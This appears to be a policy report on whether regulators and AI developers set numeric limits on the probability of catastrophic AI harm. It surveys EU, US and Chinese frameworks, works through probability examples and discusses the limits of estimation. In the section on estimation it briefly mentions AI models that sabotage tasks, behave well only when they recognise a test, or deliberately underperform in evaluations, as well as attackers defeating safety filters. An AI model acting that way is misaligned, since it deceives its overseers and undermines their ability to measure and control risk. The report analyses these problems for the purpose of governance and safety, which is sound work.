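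CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that developers choose the level of risk they accept, but argues that they cannot adjust it at will before a release because they must define it in advance. This prevents an unannounced change, but a developer can still revise its framework if it records how and why in a changelog and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. If the framework set a numeric limit, the changelog might show that the accepted probability had risen from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. It is much harder to tell whether a developer is accepting more risk when it rewrites a description of a capability.

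The AI Office receives each developer's unredacted framework and, for each model, a report with the developer's risk estimates, a "detailed justification" for accepting the risks, and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Developers need to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Some of the confidential reports could contain numeric probabilities, even though the public frameworks have none.

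### What an earlier draft would have allowed

The Code once came closer to setting a common limit. Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of general-purpose AI code of practice* notes that the first draft, from November 2024, referred to "tiers of severity". The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) let developers define risk tiers by capabilities, harmful scenarios, "expected harm", expected use, or a combination of these, so a developer could have based a tier on expected harm alone.

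The second draft also required at least one tier of unacceptable risk for each identified risk. Developers were to define their tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale" where possible, and to follow any guidance from the AI Office, including guidance on "the choice of unacceptable level of risk". Under that wording, the AI Office could have published a number that every signatory would have had to follow.

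One performance indicator proposed in the second draft was the share of identified risks for which a developer had defined an unacceptable tier, with a target of 100%. Neither this percentage nor any other in the draft measured the probability of harm, and a developer could have met the target with tiers described entirely in words. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed all such indicators. It still committed developers to keeping systemic risks "within acceptable levels" and to understanding their "severity and probability".

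By the final version, the drafters had dropped the comparable scale, the option of tiers based only on expected harm, and the reference to official guidance on unacceptable levels. They kept the requirement to justify the tiers and added detail on safety margins. In the third draft, they explained their changes only in general terms, citing feedback and a wish to simplify the text. Signatories must still interpret the final chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act, so the Office could presumably publish a view on acceptable risk without changing the Code.

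The drafts may also explain why companies describe their decisions in such similar words. METR based a template framework on the third draft. In the template, a developer judges whether a risk is unacceptable by considering "the potential scale and probability of harm" and appropriate safety margins. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Anthropic's compliance framework also refer to the "scale and probability of harm". The companies may have taken the phrase from the template or from a common source. Either way, the shared phrase is weak evidence that either company calculates a probability. The template itself defines the unacceptable tier for cyberattacks by what a model can do.

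METR (2025) updated the template for the final Code in August 2025 and included a section on deciding whether to accept a risk. METR says the template does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

### What the AI Office has added in 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

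Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the Office is enforcing against definitions it has little power over. Developers partly decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as choices. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. If the taxonomy covered risk acceptance, a developer might have to disclose whether it had a numeric limit, but would not have to adopt one.

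That criticism needs some qualification, because signatories already have to justify their acceptance criteria to the Office. If the Office found a justification inadequate, it could press the developer to change it without first publishing its own limit. Over several cases, the Office might develop a working idea of acceptable risk, but other developers would learn little from this if the cases stayed confidential.

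As of early December 2026, the AI Office appears not to have published any guidance on what level of risk is acceptable. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, instead interprets the commitment on who manages systemic risk within a company. It sets out four responsibilities (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and gives developers a checklist for allocating them. It draws on best practice in other safety-critical industries for dividing responsibilities, but not on their numeric limits.

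Comparing developers is difficult even before anyone decides how much risk to accept. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that the requirements give developers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks. Their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, so the AI Office cannot easily tell which of two models is more dangerous. If it set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, one developer might pass and another fail only because they had calculated the figure differently. A common limit would first require some agreement on how to estimate the risk.

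### California: numbers for deaths and dollars

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk". According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, the risk must be that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

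These figures set a level of severity. OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly copied them into the frameworks they wrote to comply with the law, which contains no figure for likelihood that they could have copied.

The definition uses "material" in two senses. To "materially contribute", the model has to make a real difference to the harm. In "foreseeable and material risk", the word means that the risk is large enough to matter. This excludes remote or fanciful possibilities, but the definition sets no threshold below which a risk counts as remote. xAI's "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" also lacks a threshold.

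It is also unclear whether materiality depends on likelihood alone or on likelihood and severity together. Suppose one model has a 1 in 100 annual chance of contributing to an incident that kills 60 people, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to one that kills a million. The first risk is a thousand times as likely, but the second has more expected deaths, 10 a year compared with 0.6. A developer that looked only at likelihood might dismiss the second risk as immaterial, even though people who write safety frameworks worry most about that kind of catastrophe.

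In SB 53, the word "material" determines which risks count as catastrophic and therefore fall under the law. Even a precise definition of it would not set a limit on how much risk a developer may accept before it has to stop. "Material" resembles the lower of HSE's two boundaries for British workplaces, and SB 53 has no equivalent of the upper one.

Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they apply safeguards and what thresholds they use to identify models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law does not require a numeric limit on likelihood, but a developer that includes one in its framework must comply with it.

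How California applies SB 53 could change how much developers disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as relying on companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. According to the report, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the companies' frameworks should be. If the state expected more detail, it might ask developers to explain what they mean by a material risk or to give the probabilities behind their conclusions. Developers would still decide which probabilities were acceptable unless the legislature went further.

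According to the Carnegie report, a reason to start this way is that AI changes so fast that a government acting too early may entrench ineffective rules, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy. Frameworks that call risks "low" would not help much in choosing a likelihood limit. The choice would be easier after several years of comparable risk estimates, but SB 53 will produce those only if developers have to make estimates in a comparable form.

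### New York: "unreasonable" and "probable"

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to setting an upper limit. It barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. Unlike "material", "unreasonable" describes a risk the developer may not take. It also leaves room to weigh the cost of further safeguards, much as "reasonably practicable" does in British law. New York had no published figures like HSE's to help a developer or a court interpret the term.

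The bill also used the word "probable", but as part of a test for who is responsible for a harm, rather than as a limit on how much risk a developer may take beforehand. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the RAISE Act set a narrower standard for liability than California's law, since harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. In everyday English, "probable" means more likely than not, and a 50% chance would be far too high as a limit on catastrophic risk. Under such a limit, a model with a 1 in 20 chance of enabling an attack that killed 1,000 people would pass, despite an expected loss of 50 deaths.

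Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amendments appear to have removed the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk. Illinois has since adopted an approach similar to California's, according to the Carnegie report. American states have therefore largely settled on requiring disclosure, under laws that define severity with numbers but describe likelihood only with adjectives.

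### Federal guidance and the bills before Congress

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk by an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, but states that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST expects tolerances to depend on the organisation, the use of the system, and any laws or norms that apply. It advises organisations to stop development and deployment safely when catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks sufficiently. Like the Seoul commitments, the framework sets out what to do when a risk is too high but leaves the organisation to decide when that is.

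NIST wrote its framework for every kind of AI, from hiring software to medical devices, so a single number would have made little sense. That reason for leaving out a number is weaker for a code that covers only frontier models and a few kinds of catastrophe.

Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that federal minimum standards for internal controls at six companies are due by 31 January 2027, under a voluntary accord with the White House. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Internal controls usually concern who checks a decision, what records they keep and whom they tell about problems. The standards could cover all of this thoroughly without stating an acceptable probability of catastrophe. They could also require each company to write down its risk tolerance so that an auditor can check the company against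 it.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress that would make a larger change: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None was law as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator would have to decide which models are too dangerous, so developers would no longer make the final decision alone. It could decide case by case, publish a number as guidance, or require each applicant to propose a standard, as the NRC does for newer reactors.

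### Chinese frameworks

Ziosi and colleagues cite two Chinese efforts from 2025 in their review of frontier AI risk management. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued one, an updated governance framework that grades risks by how capable an AI system is and where and how widely people use it. These factors affect both likelihood and severity, but the grade only ranks risks and doesn't give their probability.

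The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, wrote the other, a framework for developers that uses "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings. To decide whether a model has crossed a line, a developer considers the model's abilities, the people or systems that might cause harm, and the setting in which the model operates. This covers more of the path to a catastrophe than a capability threshold does. The red lines do not appear to include a maximum probability.

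## What would a framework with a numeric limit look like?

A developer with a numeric limit on likelihood would work back from that number to decide how capable its models may become and how strong its safeguards must be. No developer appears to have published such a framework, but researchers at SaferAI have described how to write one. Other researchers would give the number a smaller role, and very few people have proposed a specific number.

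### From a tolerance to thresholds

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts its method from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, ideally as probability times severity per unit of time. If severity is hard to measure, a numeric limit on probability is enough, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure.

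Next, the developer models how the harm could happen. It breaks each route to the harm into steps, such as a criminal group using a model to find flaws in a company's software, and estimates the probability of each step. Nuclear engineers do this with event trees, which follow the consequences of an initial failure, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes. An AI developer can't model every route, so it concentrates on the most severe and probable ones.

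The developer then chooses its key risk indicators, which stand in for the level of risk. Most are scores on tests of dangerous abilities, but an indicator can also be a trend outside the company, such as more criminals using AI. Campos and colleagues suggest linking test scores to the probability of harm through a Delphi survey, a structured way to collect estimates from specialists. The developer might ask the specialists which tasks a model would have to complete to give a criminal group a 10-percentage-point better chance of getting malware into a large American company, and then use those tasks as the test.

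Key control indicators measure the safeguards. They might include how often attempts to get around a model's restrictions succeed, and the level of security protecting its weights from theft. Campos and colleagues also want positive evidence that a model won't cause serious harm once it is capable of doing so. They noted in early 2025 that nobody had yet shown how to provide strong evidence of this for large language models.

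Finally, the developer pairs each risk score with the safeguard standard it requires, and stops development if its safeguards fall short of that standard. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, needs a specified level of security to keep the annual chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Choosing any two of the risk tolerance, the risk score and the safeguard standard determines the third.

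A developer could also divide the total risk it tolerates among different kinds of harm. If it expects large benefits from better coding, it could accept more risk from cyberattacks, but would then have to accept less from biological weapons. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of this work before the final training run, when commercial pressure to cut corners is lower.

SaferAI argues in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that developers choose a risk tolerance whether they realise it or not. The paper describes a typical conversation about one of Anthropic's capability thresholds. One person objects that a model with the required safeguards could still cause more than a million deaths. The other puts the chance at about 5% and considers that acceptable. They disagree partly about how much risk to accept, so no test of the model could settle the disagreement. Any threshold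 does permit some risk, but "choose" may be too strong, because a developer can adopt a threshold without anyone estimating the risk it permits.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a developer will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that somebody uses its model to carry out a particular kind of mass-casualty attack. It expects 10 attempts a year with the model's help, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success if there are no safeguards. For small probabilities:

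annual risk ≈ number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × share that safeguards fail to stop

Without safeguards, the risk is 10 × 1/1,000, or about 1 in 100 a year. That is 100 times the tolerance, so the safeguards must stop 99% of attempts. If a more capable model makes success ten times as likely, they must stop 99.9%.

| Chance that an unhindered attempt succeeds | Annual risk without safeguards | Share of attempts that safeguards must stop |
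|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 99.9% |

The first row sets the developer's capability threshold. Only a model that raises the chance of success above 1 in 100,000 needs safeguards. To apply the other rows, the developer has to match each chance of success to a test score. If specialists judged that a score of 60% corresponds to a 1 in 1,000 chance, any model scoring 60% would need safeguards that stop 99% of attempts.

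The calculation also works in reverse. If the best available safeguards stop only 95% of attempts, the developer can meet its tolerance only with models that leave the chance of success at 1 in 5,000 or lower. It would have to hold back anything more capable until its safeguards improved. It would also have to watch the number of attempts, which it doesn't control. If attempts doubled to 20 a year, the safeguards would have to stop 99.5% of them instead of 99%.

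"Stopping an attempt" here means defeating a whole attack, which is much harder than refusing one request. Safeguards can also fail all at once. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that somebody steals the model's weights, and that the same 10 attempts then go ahead without filters. Theft alone adds a risk of 2% × 1 in 100, or 1 in 5,000. That is twice the tolerance even if the filters on the developer's own service are perfect, so the developer needs a separate standard for security.

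### Using the number with more caution

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper by GovAI researchers, recommends that companies define numeric risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds. Companies would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model, because the researchers consider risk estimates too unreliable, for now, to settle such decisions.

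In the worked example, the developer would use the 1 in 10,000 tolerance to help choose the test score at which safeguards become necessary, and would then judge each model mainly by its score. It could keep a capability threshold that the risk estimate suggested was too lenient if it had good reasons to distrust the estimate or thought the capability especially beneficial. If a model's estimated risk exceeded the limit, the developer might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more thorough tests, whereas the method of Campos and colleagues would require it to stop.

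Koessler and colleagues see several advantages even in this limited use. Companies can express the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, whereas two capability thresholds that look equally strict may permit very different risks. A company that commits to a number before seeing an estimate will also find it harder to decide afterwards that the risk is acceptable. And because companies can choose how to meet the limit, they have a reason to look for cheaper and better safeguards.

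A limit also gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company could ask separate assessors about each stage of a biological attack, from the initial idea to the release of the weapon. An assessor who sees only one stage would find it harder to push the overall estimate down.

The main weakness of the proposal is that a company could disregard the limit whenever it became inconvenient by declaring the estimate unreliable. The proposal would constrain companies more if they had to publish the limit, the estimate and their reasons for departing from the limit. Like the HSE and NRC figures, the limit could then influence decisions without being automatically binding.

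The Frontier Model Forum also prefers capability thresholds for now. It expects risk thresholds to become a more direct basis for decisions "if and when robust estimation methods are available". Koessler and colleagues, by contrast, want companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds immediately, partly to find out how far they can trust the estimates.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) shows where even a rough number would help. The Forum found that the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all contain some version of the same threshold, which a model crosses if it significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, produce or use a biological weapon. The Forum acknowledges that each developer has to judge for itself what counts as "significant", which makes their standards hard to compare, and it suggests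 agreeing on a definition. A numeric tolerance would supply one. In the worked example, the help becomes significant when the chance of success passes 1 in 100,000.

### Berkeley's thresholds and the choice of baseline

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends estimating likelihood and severity and combining them to identify intolerable risks. It offers thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination and mass unemployment, but nearly all are in words. For example, a model crosses the weapons threshold if it is "substantially more useful" than sources such as the internet and technical manuals. The paper's examples of more exact thresholds use letters in place of numbers, such as AI that speeds up machine-learning research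 by y% and makes loss of control z% more likely.

They leave the numbers blank on purpose, because they mean to provide a template and call for "good, not perfect" thresholds while data are scarce. In other ways, they are stricter than Koessler and colleagues. They believe no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, and they argue that some thresholds should disregard a model's safeguards because users can so often get around them. In the worked example, that rule would prohibit any model with a risk of 1 in 100 a year without safeguards, however good its filters were.

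Raman and colleagues also point out that a developer with a numeric limit must choose whether to compare it with its average estimate or with the upper end of the plausible range. If it thinks that each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success but that the true figure could be as high as 1 in 100, its safeguards must stop 99% of attempts if it uses the average and 99.9% if it uses the upper end. Two developers with the same tolerance and the same evidence could therefore adopt very different standards.

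They could also disagree about which risk to count. Many developers assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use different baselines. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, as long as the developer measures the increase in absolute rather than relative terms.

Raman and colleagues warn that comparing each new model with the ones already available is a "slippery slope". If the limit allowed each release to add 1 in 10,000 to the annual risk from existing models, ten releases could add 1 in 1,000 while each stayed within the limit. A fixed baseline, such as the tools people had in 2023, would prevent this, although the Frontier Model Forum thinks it may become too rigid as other risks change. The alternative is to limit the total risk, which would require a way to divide it among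 competing developers.

### What figures have people proposed?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed one of the few numeric limits. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025), he starts from an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown of 1 in 10 million a year. Human extinction would be much worse, so he argues that its acceptable chance must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", which implies a current risk of about 1 in 1,000. The interview also cites much higher estimates from the heads of Google (10%) and Anthropic (25%), but these have no stated period.

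Russell's starting point is far stricter than the NRC's benchmark for core damage, 1 in 10,000 a year for each reactor, which *Affirmative safety* (2024) cites as a precedent for AI. Core damage does not always harm people outside the plant, which may explain some of the difference. If Russell had started from 1 in 10,000 and kept the rest of his reasoning, his limit on extinction would have been between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 8,000 to 80,000 expected deaths a year, compared with 8 to 80 under his own figures.

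The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is at the other extreme. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, reports that Aaronson would not consider an extinction risk below 2% a good enough reason to halt AI development. Aaronson calls this personal limit his "Faust parameter". He reasons that AI might save humanity from the many other things that threaten it. His figure covers AI development as a whole, whereas Russell's appears to be annual. Even over a century, Russell's more lenient limit adds up to only about 1 in a million, 20,000 times lower than 2%.

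Häggström, a mathematician, cautions against applying the 2% to each new model. If each release independently carried that risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. He declines to give his own limit, but notes that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He doesn't treat this calculation as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

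Other figures in this literature are illustrations or estimates:

| Figure | What it refers to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion, apparently per year | Human extinction | Russell's proposed limit |
| 2% in total | Human extinction from continued AI development | Aaronson's personal limit |
| 10% a year | A language model enabling damage to critical infrastructure | Example from Campos and colleagues |
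| 1% a year | $500 million in economic damage | Fictional example from Campos and colleagues |
| 0.01% | Increase in the risk that a malicious actor obtains a biological weapon | Example from Koessler and colleagues of a risk a company might be accepting |

The physicist Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, but he has not called for a limit on it. The name refers to Arthur Compton, who said he had approved the first nuclear test after calculating the odds of a runaway reaction at slightly less than 1 in 3 million, according to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. Compton accepted that risk, but Tegmark doesn't suggest the figure as a standard for AI. PC Gamer reports that Tegmark's own estimate for a highly advanced AI is 90%.

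Limits in other industries vary too widely to settle what the limit for AI should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. Regulators also disagree about how much stricter to be as the death toll rises. HSE's former guidance on chemical sites treated an accident with ten times as many deaths as ten times less tolerable, whereas the Dutch nuclear regulator requires it to be 100 times rarer. Even HSE's less strict rule, if applied far beyond its intended use to 8 billion deaths, would allow human extinction only once in 800 billion years, which is 800 times stricter than Russell's strictest figure.

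The alternative is to weigh harms against benefits, which few regulators have done systematically. Maritime regulators did so by using company revenue as the measure of benefit, calculating aviation's revenue for each death it causes, and applying that ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues think revenue would work badly as a measure for AI because it may not reflect gains such as scientific advances.

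### Who should choose the number?

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the question "How safe is safe enough?" to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop risk analysis for nuclear power. The paper treats it as a question of both science and public policy. Specialists can estimate how many people a technology may kill, but this doesn't qualify them to decide how many deaths other people should accept.

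Most of the researchers who favour numeric limits would not leave developers to set them. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives, since much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the tolerance through a democratic process. Until then, they want each developer to publish its own tolerance, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the standards of other industries. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. Russell, in an interview with NDTV, asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence".

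If a regulator chose the limit, not everyone at risk would have a say. An AI catastrophe could cross borders, and Raman and colleagues point out that damage a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic in a poorer one. A limit set in Washington or Brussels would in effect apply to many people who can't vote there.

Häggström considers whether each person's consent should be necessary, as it is in medicine. If everyone had a veto, no project that affected many people could go ahead, but without a veto, the term "informed consent" would be misleading. He therefore argues for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. Even then, a majority could accept a risk on behalf of people who had voted against it.

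A number can't resolve this conflict, because it doesn't show who gains and who may be harmed. Suppose a model brings its developer and customers £10 billion a year in benefits and creates a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of killing a million people. The expected loss is 100 deaths a year, or about £165 million at the value HSE's guidance used in 2008. The model would easily pass a simple cost-benefit test, whether the people at risk shared in the £10 billion or received none of it.

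HSE's limits make some allowance for whether people choose to take a risk, since they permit workers to face ten times the risk that members of the public may face. A worker at a chemical plant is paid to be there and can look for another job. People who never use an AI model could still die in a catastrophe it helped to cause, and they have no comparable way to avoid the risk.

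## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be estimated well enough?

A numeric limit is useful only if somebody can tell whether a model meets it. Nobody can yet give a trustworthy single figure for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Researchers have used some data to make rough estimates for biological attacks and cyberattacks, but experts' answers can easily differ by a factor of 100. For loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people can't stop it, the published figures are little more than averaged opinions.

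Whether a rough range is good enough depends on the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. A developer that puts its risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 knows that it is over the limit, even though it can't tell by how much. If its range were 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, which is no wider, it couldn't tell whether it was over the limit, because the limit falls inside that range.

### How much a clean record proves

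The simplest way to estimate a rate is to count events. With catastrophes the count should be zero, but zero events in a large number of trials still provide some evidence. If each of n independent trials has the same chance p of a harmful event, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

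The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails.

A model that does well in testing can still fail many times in use, because developers use their models so much. Suppose a model has 10,000 opportunities to sabotage a task in testing and never does so. Its true rate of sabotage could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, it would sabotage about 3,000 of the next ten million similar tasks. The probability of a catastrophe depends partly on this rate, but also on how much damage the sabotage does, and most acts might do little.

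For catastrophes themselves, each year counts as one trial. Four years without a catastrophe, roughly the time since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, would still be compatible with a 50% annual chance of one. It would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show by counting alone that the annual risk is below 1 in 10,000.

Engineers get around this problem by testing the parts of an accident separately. If a disaster requires three safeguards to fail, 300 trials of each without a failure can show that each fails less than 1 time in 100. If the safeguards fail independently, those 900 trials support a combined rate below one in a million. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single event, such as the theft of an administrator's password, disables all three, the true rate is at least 1 in 1,000.

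The trials must also resemble real use. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) points out that people may use a released model in ways that differ greatly from its training and from red-teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. Red-teaming also depends on the testers' skill and imagination, and an attacker may have more of both. Three million easy tests could therefore reveal very little about a difficult case that none of them included.

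### Why AI risks are hard to estimate

Nuclear engineers estimated the chance of a meltdown before any commercial reactor of the type they were studying had suffered one, by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. The most common objection to estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe, that there have been none from which to calculate a rate, would have ruled out those estimates too. Where records are missing, regulators can also use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used this successfully for nuclear plants.

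AI models are harder to assess than reactors because, as Wisakanto and colleagues point out, nobody can easily divide a modern model into parts with known failure rates. That makes it hard to calculate how often the model itself will fail. They compare the task to assessing a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. The difficulty matters less for misuse, because many steps in an attack happen outside the model. A terrorist who gets good instructions still has to obtain materials, grow a pathogen and release it, and researchers can study each of those steps.

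Another objection is that attackers adapt. Suppose 1 wording in 10,000 defeats a model's safety filter. Random testing would put the filter's failure rate at 1 in 10,000, but an attacker who finds the wording can reuse and share it, so the failure rate for that attacker is close to 100%. A developer can partly deal with this by hiring testers who also adapt and measuring how often a determined attacker eventually succeeds, rather than how often a single request gets through.

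Analysts in other fields estimate the risk from human opponents. A common method in cybersecurity estimates how often attackers will strike, how vulnerable the target is and how much each successful attack will cost. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) consider such methods a useful start, but warn that they were designed for human attackers whose abilities are fairly stable. Jackson and colleagues also expect the baseline to disappear, because as criminals use AI routinely, often without anyone knowing, it becomes harder to find out how often attacks would have succeeded without it. Researchers may then have to measure AI's effect in experiments with volunteers.

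The worst route to a catastrophe may be one that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) calls this "radical uncertainty", meaning that people cannot conceive of all the relevant events. In workplace or drug safety, the possible failures are often well known, but with AI, Kasirzadeh suggests, an attacker might combine several models that are each safe alone. Even a known kind of threat can arrive by an overlooked route. Anthropic's February risk report, for example, left out the platforms on which contractors had used models without biological weapons filters.

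Unforeseen routes to catastrophe can only add to the total probability, so the sum over the known routes is a lower bound. If the known routes add up to 1 in 1,000 a year and the limit is 1 in 10,000, the developer is over the limit whatever the other routes add. If they add up to 1 in 100,000, the developer can't conclude that it is within the limit without allowing for routes it has missed. This objection therefore weakens a claim that the risk is acceptably low much more than a claim that it is too high. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an ample buffer for unknown risks, but nobody has a well-tested way to decide its size.

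Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Jackson and colleagues report that the 22 experts at a workshop raised this problem, along with developers' selective reporting of results and benchmarks that have become too easy. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of them. Then only 30,000 of three million tests without a failure provide evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, and the upper bound on its failure rate there rises from one in a million to 1 in 10,000. In practice, the tester also doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognises.

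One response is for the developer to assume that the model will attempt something harmful, and to estimate only the chance that it succeeds despite the safeguards. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the probability that the model both attempts harm and succeeds can't be higher. This upper bound is cautious, but the developer still has to know the model's full capabilities. A model that deliberately performed badly in tests could make the safeguards look stronger than they were.

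Finally, an estimate can go out of date within months. In a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that collects and evaluates predictions, most of the biologists and forecasters did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The researchers had also asked how large the risk would be if AI reached that level. Such a conditional estimate remains useful when progress is faster than expected, because readers can switch to the figure for the more capable model, though they still need to trust that the test score was a good indicator of danger.

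### Epidemics: the best evidence so far

The study behind those forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, is probably the clearest attempt to put numbers on a catastrophic risk from AI. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how that probability would change under thirteen scenarios for what AI could do.

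| Scenario | Median expert's annual probability |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the combined safeguards, developers would keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against attempts to get around their restrictions, and major economies would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. Developers control only some of these measures, so the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% doesn't measure what a developer could achieve alone.

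These medians can be compared with a limit. By the experts' estimates, AI that helps half of non-experts make influenza adds about 0.95 percentage points to the annual risk, or roughly 1 in 105. With safeguards, it adds 0.1 points, or 1 in 1,000. If a regulator allowed AI to add no more than 1 in 10,000, both would be too high. However, the figure with safeguards is a difference of only 0.1 points between two medians, and small changes in the experts' answers could double it or reduce it to zero.

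A follow-up study tested some of the forecasters' judgment against an experiment. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI for biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet and several AI models from mid-2025, some without their biological safeguards. The other group could use only the internet. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many people in each group would complete all three core tasks.

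| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
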